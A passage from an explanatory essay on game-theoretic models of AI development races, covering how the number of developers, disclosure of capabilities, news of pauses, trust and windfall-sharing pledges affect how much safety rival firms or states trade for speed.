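But a company that expects to remain alone in the market gains less from customers by being safer. They can't switch to a safer product, although they can still refuse to buy. Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that keeping out all future competitors would probably reduce the market incentive for safety without eliminating it. With no rivals, nobody can point to a competitor's better safeguards, and a commitment to match competitors' standards has no effect.

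Removing a rival removes one reason to rush, but a single developer still ignores harm to the public that it doesn't pay for. Suppose a safe product is worth as much to customers as it earns for the company, and an unsafe one does 20 times that much damage, of which the company pays a twentieth. A test can catch 80 percent of unsafe products. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas for a monopolist, the company releases without testing if the chance that its product is unsafe is below 56 percent. Testing first would be better for society unless that chance was below 11 percent.

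Pinter finds that concentration can either reduce or increase diversion. When one controller directs the AI agents of many firms, it considers the danger that diversion creates for all of those firms, which favours less diversion. But it also considers that diversion holds down the wages they pay, which favours more.

Dependence on one supplier is a danger in its own right. Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning about single points of failure: if banks, hospitals and security systems all rely on a few models, one flaw can disrupt them together. Extra developers help with this only if their systems fail in different ways. Suppose each developer's system has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw:

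| | Chance that every system is flawed | Chance that at least one is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 10% |
| Two developers, unrelated flaws | 1% | 19% |
| Two developers, correlation of 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

A second developer helps a hospital that needs a working backup a lot if its technology differs from the first developer's, but only a little if it doesn't. When any one flawed system could cause a catastrophe, however, adding a second developer increases the risk, and using a different technology increases it further.

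## Does knowing a rival's progress raise the risk?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They call this an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. Governments and campaigners often ask AI companies to be more open about what their systems can do, and this result is a reason for caution about such requests.

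### Why ignorance is safest

Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Ceiling μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0% | 37% | 5% |

A team that doesn't know how strong it is has to assume that it is average. With one rival, it expects to win half the time, and whenever it wins, it faces the risk it created by skipping precautions. A team that knows it is weak expects to win only rarely, so it loses little by skipping them.

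Strong teams don't make up for this by taking extra care. At any level of enmity, knowing its own capability never makes a team more careful than an ignorant one. In the top row, for example, ignorant teams choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows it has the highest possible capability also chooses 0.5, because rivals just below it could overtake it if it took more care. Every weaker team chooses a lower level.

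Private information (each team knows only its own capability) and public information (each knows everyone's) tie in the top row because they produce the same average safety level. When enmity is 1, a team with private information chooses a safety level equal to the lead it would expect to have if it won. If its capability is 0.8 and its one rival is weaker, the rival is at 0.4 on average, so the team expects a lead of 0.4 and chooses that safety level. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its actual lead, which might be 0.1 or 0.7 but is also 0.4 on average. The tie holds for any number of teams as long as μ is at most 1. Above that, leads can exceed 1 but safety can't, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information.

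When enmity is low, public information is safer than private information. If enmity is 0.5, a visible lead of 0.3 is enough for a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up doesn't mind losing very much. Teams that can't see each other never choose a safety level above their own capability, however low enmity is. If every team's safety level equalled its capability, all their scores would be zero, and any team could win by reducing its precautions very slightly. This is why private information is so much worse in the bottom row.

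When μ is high, private information is safer than public information. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, one close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners. With enmity at 0.5, doubling μ from 4 to 8 reduces the risk to a quarter of its earlier level under private information, but only to about half under public information.

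The effect also depends on the number of teams, because when there are many, at least one is nearly always close to the leader. When e = 0.5 and μ = 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk by 14 percentage points with two teams, by 5 with five teams and by less than 2 with ten. When μ = 4, it raises the risk by 7 points with two teams and by 23 with five.

Companies that test their own models know something about their own progress, so the practical choice is between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

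### When luck also decides the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states racing for a dangerous military technology. They keep the choice between safety and speed and the three information settings, but let luck influence who wins. A state's odds of winning are exp(m × lead), where m is decisiveness and the lead is the state's capability minus its safety, less the same figure for its rival.

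Luck matters most to rivals who know they are level. If one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is es × mε/4. The expected cost is ε/2, since it would have won half the time anyway. In equilibrium the two are equal:

s = 2/(em)

With enmity at 0.9, equally capable rivals take full precautions if decisiveness is below about 2.2. At a decisiveness of 6, their safety level is 0.37. The table compares equally capable rivals with rivals whose capability differs by one unit. One unit is the amount of capability a state gives up by going from no precautions to full precautions.

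| Decisiveness | Risk if level | Risk if one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

At a decisiveness of 6, a leader that knows it is one unit ahead takes every precaution. The laggard takes few, but wins only 15 percent of the time. So disclosure makes rivals compete less if it shows they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to get ahead if it shows they are close.

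Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky overall than private information, except when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier of the two above a decisiveness of 6. As luck becomes more important, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because a small edge no longer decides the race. States that can't see each other's capabilities respond more slowly. A weak state still expects to be behind and still gambles, and luck now lets it win more often. A race in which no state knows any capabilities, including its own, remains at least as safe as one with private information.

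Secrecy doesn't always lower the risk, even when the higher score is certain to win, as in the 2013 model. Under that rule, the risk in the same case is 49 percent whether information is private or public.

The ranking of public and private information changes because luck helps decide the winner, not because Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's safety. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This is weak evidence, because customers or the labs' own values could explain the investment just as well as luck.

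### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with military history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States couldn't check, believed it was far behind, and rushed to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of them, compared with its own 40. On this reading, an honest Soviet count might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

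The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a race that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. He then gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January.

These cases show that information about a rival can change the pace of a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety. Learning that a rival is behind also doesn't necessarily slow a project that is already funded and under way. Nobody knows how many missiles the United States would have built if it had known the truth in 1957. After learning that it was ahead, it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would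 fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that decisiveness can grow during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more about what building a bomb would require, and the United States greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same course, publishing information about capabilities will be most useful while nobody knows which approach will work, and will become more dangerous once developers can see what remains to be done.

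### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

All of this concerns a rival's capability, but a developer may also want to know about its conduct, such as whether it is still training larger models or has paused. In a game where everyone chooses once, knowing this makes no difference because nobody can respond, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, developers can.

Two firms advance at the same speed until each one stops, and neither can restart. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from its existing technology, though its rival can erode those profits by continuing to advance.

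If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go on indefinitely. Another month of development raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them, so a firm on its own would stop when the monthly chance of that loss reaches the same percentage. Suppose a month of progress raises a monopolist's profits by 2 percent, because its product gets better, but raises a firm's profits by 3 percent if an equally advanced rival has stopped, because the firm also takes customers from that rival. In every equilibrium, development at the frontier stops somewhere between the points where the monthly chance of loss reaches 2 percent and 3 percent.

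The lower bound holds because the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. The upper bound holds because at 3 percent a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped, so the rival can safely stop first. The firms may stop together at the upper bound, or one may stop earlier while the other continues for a time, still below that bound. Competition therefore takes the frontier further than a monopolist would, but only by a limited amount.

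### When the news is slow

Now suppose one firm stops, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses business and still faces the danger from its rival's work.

If a unit of time is a year, the race in the main numerical example of *Racing to Ruin* has a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent. The outcomes below are measured in years of current profit and assume an average delay of six months where the delay matters.

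| Outcome for a firm | Value |
|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |
| It stops first, and the rival stops on hearing of it | 6.3 |
| It stops only on hearing that the rival has stopped | 8.1 |
| Both stop at the same time | 10 |

If news of a rival's pause is slow enough to arrive, stopping first is worth less than racing, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In this example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. It would have to exceed two and a half years in a less dangerous race, with a hazard of 25 percent a year and the profit and discount rates from the main example of Fudenberg and Koh's other model. A company would probably hear rumours of a pause long before that.

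The model, however, assumes that the news is always true and conclusive. A rumour can be false or inconclusive, and so can a press release from a company that might be training its next model in secret. If conclusive proof never arrives, the delay is effectively infinite.

Even with faster news, each firm would still rather stop second, which is worth 8.1 in the table, than first, which is worth 6.3. Both may therefore carry on past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. Economists call this a war of attrition. It is short when news is fast, because outlasting the rival then brings little advantage while every extra month of racing hurts both. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

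### How much trust a stop requires

The firms in that analysis are sure that their rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. They call it a "crazy type", although a developer might behave this way because it thought the danger was imaginary. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival not being a crazy type.

At low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race. At medium trust, either both firms race forever or any firm that is not a crazy type stops immediately, without waiting for proof. At high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so an endless race between two reasonable firms is still possible but can no longer be certain. If the odds that the rival is reasonable are twice the minimum for high trust, the chance of such a race is at most 25 percent. At three times the minimum, it is at most 11 percent.

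The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these boundaries for the very dangerous race:

| Average delay of news | Low trust is below | High trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Faster news of a rival's progress can first remove and then restore the chance that two firms both stop. If their trust in each other is 8.3 percent and the news takes three years to arrive, both can stop. If it takes one or two years, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes six months, the firms are in the high-trust range and can both stop.

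Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can raise the risk, because it tempts each firm to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. With a three-year delay, a firm that waits would risk disaster for a long time, so it prefers to stop on the agreed date and hope its rival does too. With a two-year delay, waiting is less risky and becomes the better choice, but then both firms wait and neither stops. Once the delay is down to about six and a half months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow.

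The trust levels in the table are low because the race is nearly hopeless, so a firm gives up little by stopping. In the less dangerous race, with a 25 percent hazard and a six-month delay, a firm needs about 50 percent trust before it will stop first. With the same payoffs but four rivals that all had to stop too, it would need about 84 percent trust in each. Distrust therefore seems a more serious obstacle than delays in getting news.

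Faster news also does harm only within a narrow range of trust. Firms must be willing to stop on a given date without proof that the other is stopping too, and rival AI companies might never be willing to do that. If they insist on seeing the other stop first, faster news can only help.

### Scores, internal models and audits

Companies and assessors publish several kinds of information, which have different effects in these game-theoretic models. A benchmark score, which is an AI model's result on a standard test, shows capability. From published scores, a leading company can learn that it has time for precautions, or two companies can learn that they are level and that a small edge might matter. The second effect is more likely when several companies have similar scores. But a score is almost no evidence of whether a company has slowed down, since the company can publish a modest result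 while training a much stronger model.

Information about systems a company has built but not released is more sensitive. Rivals who can only guess at these systems might overestimate them and rush, as the United States did over Soviet missiles. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, hidden capability also makes it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace, because one of them can race without being noticed. But news that a rival's unreleased system is slightly ahead could also intensify the race, as Sputnik did.

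An outside assessor can learn about internal systems without telling rivals who is ahead. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR published conclusions about the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

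That limits the danger of a Sputnik effect, but it also hides whether a particular rival has slowed down, which a company would need to know before slowing down on that condition. Companies could also redact private information or drop out without public notice. METR described the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. If a company sped up in April, the change could have gone unreported for more than half a year.

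Reviews of a single company come closer to reporting conduct. In October and November 2026, METR published outside reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, those on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and on the risks of automating research. A rival can learn from such a review whether the company's account of its risks stands up to outside scrutiny, but not whether the company would pause or already has. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. That is closer to a report on speed, and could reassure rivals or alarm them.

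Companies can disclose how they behave without revealing much about what their models can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR post from January 2025, argues that labs don't have to share everything about their models, but asks them to publish how they will decide whether to scale up, which dangerous capabilities they find and how they limit the risks. It also asks them to protect whistleblowers who report that a lab is breaking its own rules. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping helps only if others can tell that it is real.

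Firms are likely to be least willing to disclose their progress when the stakes are highest. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from revealing breakthroughs. A legal duty to disclose could overcome this, but applying it to every firm may cause other problems. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, study firms with private evidence about whether a risky project is worth pursuing, and find that policies promoting disclosure by all of them can backfire, especially when competition is severe. Neither model covers news that a rival has paused. To share that news, a rule could require companies to report the start and end of large training runs to an inspector, who would promptly tell the other companies whether an agreed pause was holding and keep test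 scores private.

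## The assumptions that decide the effect of numbers

The published models differ on whether adding developers leads to more corner-cutting, mainly because they reward different things. The small model below can give either answer, depending on three numbers. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the published papers.

### Three rewards

In one model, N identical developers each choose a level of haste, x, from 0 (every precaution) to 1 (none). A developer's chance of winning is proportional to x^r(1 − x)^q. The winner receives x^d(1 − x) on average, where 1 − x is the chance that its system works, and the losers get nothing. If a developer wins, the chance of disaster is therefore its x.

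- r is the reward for speed. If nothing else counted, a developer that doubled its haste would double its odds against a rival at r = 1 and multiply them by eight at r = 3.
- q is the market's reward for safety. At q = 4, a system that is 10 percent more likely to work improves its developer's odds by 46 percent.
- d is the value of arriving early even without rivals, for instance because lenders are waiting. At d = 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its haste to double the value of a working system.

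Suppose every developer has settled on x and one of them adds a tiny amount ε. Its prize changes by a proportion ε × (d/x − 1/(1 − x)). Its chance of winning changes by a proportion ε × m × (r/x − q/(1 − x)), where m = (N − 1)/N is the chance that somebody else would have won. The m is there because a developer can only gain chances that its rivals now have. In equilibrium the two changes add up to zero, which gives

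x/(1 − x) = (d + rm)/(1 + qm)

With one developer, m is 0, so r and q have no effect. With two, m is 0.5, and with five it is 0.8, but it never reaches 1. If r is greater than q × d, the right-hand side rises with m, so more developers mean more haste. If r is less than q × d, more developers mean less haste.

A lone developer sets x/(1 − x) equal to d to make the prize as valuable as possible. The ratio most likely to win the race is r/q. The formula is a weighted average of d and r/q, and each added developer shifts weight from d to r/q. Rivals therefore make a developer more careful only if the ratio most likely to win is more careful than the one it would choose alone.

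| r | q | d | One developer | Two | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 74% | 78% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

The last row has the same reward for safety as the third, but here competition makes developers hastier, because a lone developer with little reason to hurry is already more careful than the market demands. The case for competition is therefore strongest where a lone developer would hurry anyway.

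Most models of an AI race leave out q. The nearest published counterpart is Tsoy's model, in which firms that use AI lose money when it fails. Consider a safety improvement that cuts one firm's costs by 1 percent of the gap between cost and the highest price customers would pay. If the firms' products are close substitutes, the model's formulas imply that this raises the firm's profit by 3.3 percent with two firms and 7.3 percent with five. The reward for safety therefore grows with competition as a share of profit, but each firm still buys less safety as rivals join, because its profit is smaller and the training data costs the same. In the illustration, a developer gives up speed for safety instead of money, and the speed is worth less to it as the expected prize shrinks. Whether competition encourages care can depend on which loss is larger, the money or the time. For a frontier developer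 it is probably the time, though the expense of a safety team may also matter to a small company.

### The second developer makes the most difference

For any values of r, q and d that make the number of developers matter, the second developer changes haste by more than all later ones combined, whether upwards or downwards. In the first row of the table, the second adds 17 percentage points and all later ones together add 10. This is because going from one developer to two raises m from 0 to 0.5, half of its whole range, and haste responds less to m the higher m already is.

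Gan's calibration follows the same pattern. In it, a single developer faces the same choice as a group under a common rule, so adding a second developer raises the risk by 47 percentage points, more than twice the increase from adding a third.

In the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, however, the third team can add more risk than the second if developers have precautions to spare. The risk in that race also keeps rising towards 100 percent as teams join, while in the illustration it levels off at 60 percent. In the race, a given cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning in a large field as in a small one. With 100 teams, each has only a 1 percent chance, so the same cut raises that chance by a much larger proportion. It is as if r grew with the number of developers. This fits a market in which the top-scoring model wins every customer and many companies are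 close behind. If customers are spread over several good models, the levelling off seems more plausible.

For an industry that already has several frontier developers, the reward for speed, r, matters more than the exact number of developers. With q = 0 and d = 0.5, merging five developers into four reduces haste by one percentage point, as does cutting r by 6 percent. Two developers with r = 3 have a haste of 67 percent, compared with 57 percent for five developers with r = 1. The two are hastier than those five whenever their r is above 1.6. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide for comparing risk between periods when the value of a lead differed.

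### What a newcomer brings

The illustration doesn't include budgets, so a newcomer with its own chips looks the same as one that takes chips from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of compute among more firms, while in Gan's model each newcomer adds a full set of its own.

Whether new firms split a fixed total of resources or add their own affects how soon AI arrives more than how carefully each firm behaves. In the earlier example, where firms split 100 units, combined speed rose from 20 with two firms to 29 with five. If each of the five firms had 50 units instead of 20, each would still put two-sevenths of its resources into speed and the risk would be the same, but combined speed would be about 71.

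Arriving sooner is itself dangerous if safety research needs time, as it does in Gan's model. In that model, a fourth developer that brings its own compute raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent. If the four developers had to share the compute of three, the risk would be about 79 percent by Gan's formulas. The added compute therefore accounts for about a third of the increase, and the stronger incentive to race accounts for the rest.

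A real newcomer can either divide the existing pool or add to it. If a court splits a company in two, or researchers leave a company and take part of its computing contracts, the pool stays the same size. A new company that raises money and orders chips adds to the pool, unless chip factories are already running at capacity, in which case it mostly outbids other buyers.

### Whether a newcomer adds danger of its own

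In the illustration, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The risk from the whole race therefore equals the risk created by the winner's haste, and it falls when developers are more cautious.

Suppose instead that every developer releases its system, that the systems fail independently, and that one failure ruins the prize for everyone. The developers make the same choices as before, because a rival's failure reduces a developer's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever that developer does. But the risk of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − x)^N. In the case with q = 4 and d = 0.5, where competition makes each developer more careful, this risk rises from 33 percent with one developer to 44 percent with two and 74 percent with five.

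The condition r > qd therefore determines only whether each individual developer becomes hastier. For two developers together to be as safe as one, q would have to be about 7, and for five, about 18. At q = 18, a system 10 percent more likely to work would improve its developer's odds more than fivefold, which is hard to imagine when failures are rare and customers can't see them.

The risk is highest if the systems fail independently. If they all share the same flaws, they fail together and the risk falls back to x. Frontier developers use similar methods, so the actual risk is probably somewhere in between. But their safeguards can still differ a lot, and a criminal needs only one system that will help.

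Total risk also keeps rising in Gan's model if every developer adds its own hazard, even though developers beyond the third make each other slightly more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, only the leader is dangerous, so a newcomer that stays behind adds no hazard. Much of the disagreement over numbers is about whether developers behind the leader are dangerous too, a physical fact that can't be established through game theory.

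### Whether developers can change course

Each developer in the illustration chooses only once. If the same contest recurs with every generation of models, each developer can limit its haste on condition that the others do too. With r = 1, q = 0 and d = 0.5, and ignoring the chance that a disaster ends the series, the developers would jointly do best at 33 percent haste however many there are, because one of them wins the prize in any case.

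A developer that cheats for one generation raises its expected payoff by 10 percent if it has one rival and by 27 percent if it has four, because it can take the prize from more rivals. If the others then race in every later generation, the cheater loses 8 percent of its payoff each time with one rival and 15 percent with four. With one rival, the threat of this loss is enough to keep everyone at 33 percent if developers value the next generation at least 56 percent as much as the current one. With four rivals, they must value it at least 64 percent as much. If cheating takes two generations to detect, these thresholds rise to 75 and 80 percent. A longer delay in detection therefore weakens this agreement more than adding three developers does.

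That calculation assumes that developers can tell who has cheated and all expect the agreement to hold. Racing is also an equilibrium, so the ability to respond makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Adding developers can make a race go further even when they respond to each other immediately. In an example in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's profit depend on its own progress, which raises profit at a rate β, and on its market share, which depends on relative capability with a sensitivity γ. When two firms are equally capable, progress raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2, which is the numerator of the illustration with m = 0.5. Development has to stop by the time the hazard reaches that rate.

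With N firms, the same profit function puts this ceiling at β + γm. If β is 0.3 and γ is 1, as in one of the paper's charts, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.3 for a lone firm, 0.8 for two and 1.1 for five. Adding the second firm again raises the ceiling more than adding the next three together, though in some equilibria development stops before reaching it.

Rivalry affects the ceiling much less in another of their examples, where better technology only lowers a firm's production costs. With a constant hazard, two firms in this example go at most 15 percent further than a firm whose rival never got started. A bigger market also makes them stop sooner, because a firm with high margins gains proportionally less from cutting its costs again.

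### Sharing the winner's profits

If the reward for winning matters more than the number of developers, one way to slow a race is to make losing less painful. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where it lowers enmity, meaning how bad it is for a developer if a rival wins.

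Let τ be the share of the windfall that the winner gives away, and let w be how little the firms value the donations, from 0 (as much as a win of their own) to 1 (no more than a disaster). Enmity then falls from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

A firm values the donated part equally whether it or a rival makes the donation, so only the part that the winner keeps is worth cutting corners for. With e = 0.5 and w = 0.2, a pledge of half the windfall lowers enmity to 0.28. If the capability ceiling is 2 and everyone's capability is public, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

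| Share pledged | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 45% |
| Half | 13% | 29% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

A pledge of about 63 percent makes five firms as safe as two firms that pledge nothing.

Firms also have more reason to sign the pledge when there are more of them. Before they know who is ahead, two firms gain from pledging everything if w is below about 0.42, and five gain if it is below about 0.67. Because 0.67 is higher than their enmity, the five would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. Without the pledge, each expects so little from the race that almost any safe outcome is an improvement.

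The pledge can still appeal to a leader that knows its position. If it is 0.2 ahead, it can manage a safety level of only 0.4 without a pledge. A pledge of 65 percent lets it take full precautions and raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87, even after the donation. But a leader that is 0.5 or more ahead takes full precautions anyway, so it would gain nothing from the donation. It therefore makes sense to agree on the clause before any developer has a lead that large.

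Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm is the only one to give up its profits. But a single refusal would then stop the clause from taking effect, and a larger field has more firms that might refuse. Enforcement is a harder problem because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognised, a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause can also share only what is divisible, so it would have little effect on a founder who wants to be first for its own sake.

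Sharing has a similar effect in Gan's model. If the winner had to split half of its prize equally among all three developers, the part of the industry's value that depends on winning would fall from 50 to 25 percent. In Gan's sensitivity tests, that change lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Removing one of the three developers lowers it slightly less, to 53 percent.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may support industry-wide regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would be careful about safety if it were unregulated.

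### The models side by side

The table compares the main models by the assumptions that most affect how the number of developers changes the risk. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by Tan, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the competitors are states. None of the models in which developers can respond to each other is also used to calculate how the risk changes with the number of developers, for example from two to five. The evidence that having more developers increases the risk therefore comes almost entirely from models in which each developer chooses only once.

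| Model | Whose system can cause a disaster | What a newcomer brings | Can rivals respond? | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | The winner's | Only its own entry | No | More haste if r > qd, less if r < qd |
| Armstrong and colleagues, no or public information | The winner's | A new draw of capability | No | Risk rises, unless all still take full precautions |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information | The winner's | A new draw of capability | No | Risk usually rises, but can fall in small fields |
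| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's, and partly the loser's | A new draw of capability | No | Safety falls when no state knows its own capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The winner's | A slice of a fixed pool | No | Speed and risk rise |
| Gan | Every developer's | Its own compute | No | Risk rises in the calibrated cases |
| Tan | The first to deploy | Another possible first mover | No | Little change in the threshold for deploying |
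| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The leader's | Two firms only | Yes, by changing speed | Not worked out; two firms can pace if the danger is high enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | The leader's, until all stop | Mainly two firms | Yes, by stopping for good | Two firms go at least as far as one, up to a ceiling |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Any that deploys | Two states, with a three-state extension | Yes, by waiting or deploying | Depends on enmity and on who is behind |
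| Choi and colleagues | Any that releases | A second product | Yes, after seeing a release | Competition can cause premature release or too little early release, depending on the danger |
| Tsoy | Accidents at firms using the AI | Another seller to the same customers | No | Each firm buys less safety, but still more than suits the industry |

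## Experiments and other industries

Researchers can't test these game-theoretic models by adding a frontier developer and watching how the others respond. Instead, they have put volunteers and AI models in the developers' place in small games, and have studied other fields where some people face more competition than others. Very few of these studies vary the number of rivals. Most compare having a rival with having none, or track how two rivals react to each other.

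### A race in many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race game that later experiments adapted. Teams need a fixed number of steps to finish. Safe steps have a cost, while unsafe steps are free and faster. The teams split a market each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that takes only unsafe steps has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If half its steps are unsafe, the risk is half as large.

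The 100 teams race each other in random pairs, and they tend to copy teams that have earned more rather than work out an equilibrium. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last step.

Suppose the prize is close and so large that earnings along the way hardly matter, and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The model scores teams by what they earn per unit of time. If the prize is worth 1 and a safe team needs one unit of time to finish, two safe teams earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams split the prize in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 0.75 × (1 − p). An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 1.5 × (1 − p), and the safe team gets nothing. This gives three zones:

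- If p is below 33 percent, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, and unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, and think that regulation there could do harm.
- If p is between 33 and 78 percent, the teams would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe play still spreads. In this dilemma zone, regulation would help.
- If p is above 78 percent, safe play spreads without regulation. This is the compliance zone.

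The upper limit comes from adding up what a team earns against each kind of rival. A safe team earns 0.5 in total and an unsafe team earns 2.25 × (1 − p), so the safe team earns more once p passes 78 percent.

The innovation zone includes cases with a 30 percent chance of disaster, so the name fits only if nobody outside the race gets hurt. Han and colleagues count only the teams' earnings, and including losses to the public would shrink the zone. They also tested a version in which a disaster destroys the earnings of the unsafe team's rival, and found the same limits, because a safe team that loses a short race has almost no earnings to lose.

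The dilemma zone grows when more teams take part in each race. The formulas give these limits on p for unsafe teams that are 1.5 times as fast:

| Teams in each race | All earn more if all are unsafe | One team gains by being unsafe when the others are safe | Unsafe play spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 33% | Below 67% | Below 78% |
| 3 | Below 33% | Below 78% | Below 88% |
| 5 | Below 33% | Below 87% | Below 94% |
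| 10 | Below 33% | Below 93% | Below 98% |

The first limit stays the same because the teams share the prize equally whether all are safe or all are unsafe. The others rise because each added team shrinks a safe team's share of the prize, while a lone unsafe team still takes all of it. At a risk of 70 percent, two teams are in an assurance game and five are in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a long race, by contrast, most of a team's payoff comes from what it earns in each round. In the main example, the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs each team 1. Two safe teams earn 1 each, and two unsafe teams earn 2 × (1 − p) each. If nobody detects unsafe steps, teams that copy their rivals outcompete teams that are always unsafe when p is above 25 percent. An unsafe team can exploit a copying team for only one round, while copying teams that meet each other stay safe throughout.

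Under the formula in *To regulate or not*, this 25 percent limit is the same for any number of teams. The ability to respond seems to cancel out the effect of numbers only because the formula makes the questionable assumption that teams run no risk of a setback when they answer unsafe steps with their own. If they ran the same risk as the teams they copy, the limit would be 50 percent with two teams and 75 percent with three, because each team would still pay the full cost of safety out of a smaller share of the market.

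Safety may depend on which developers compete with each other, as well as on how many there are. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated players who raced only their neighbours in a network. When every player had four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when any player could race any other. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe play became much rarer, and the researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole field through a few well-connected developers. However, the simulations involve up to about a thousand players who copy one another. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the well-connected ones may not have many others to influence.

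### People playing the game

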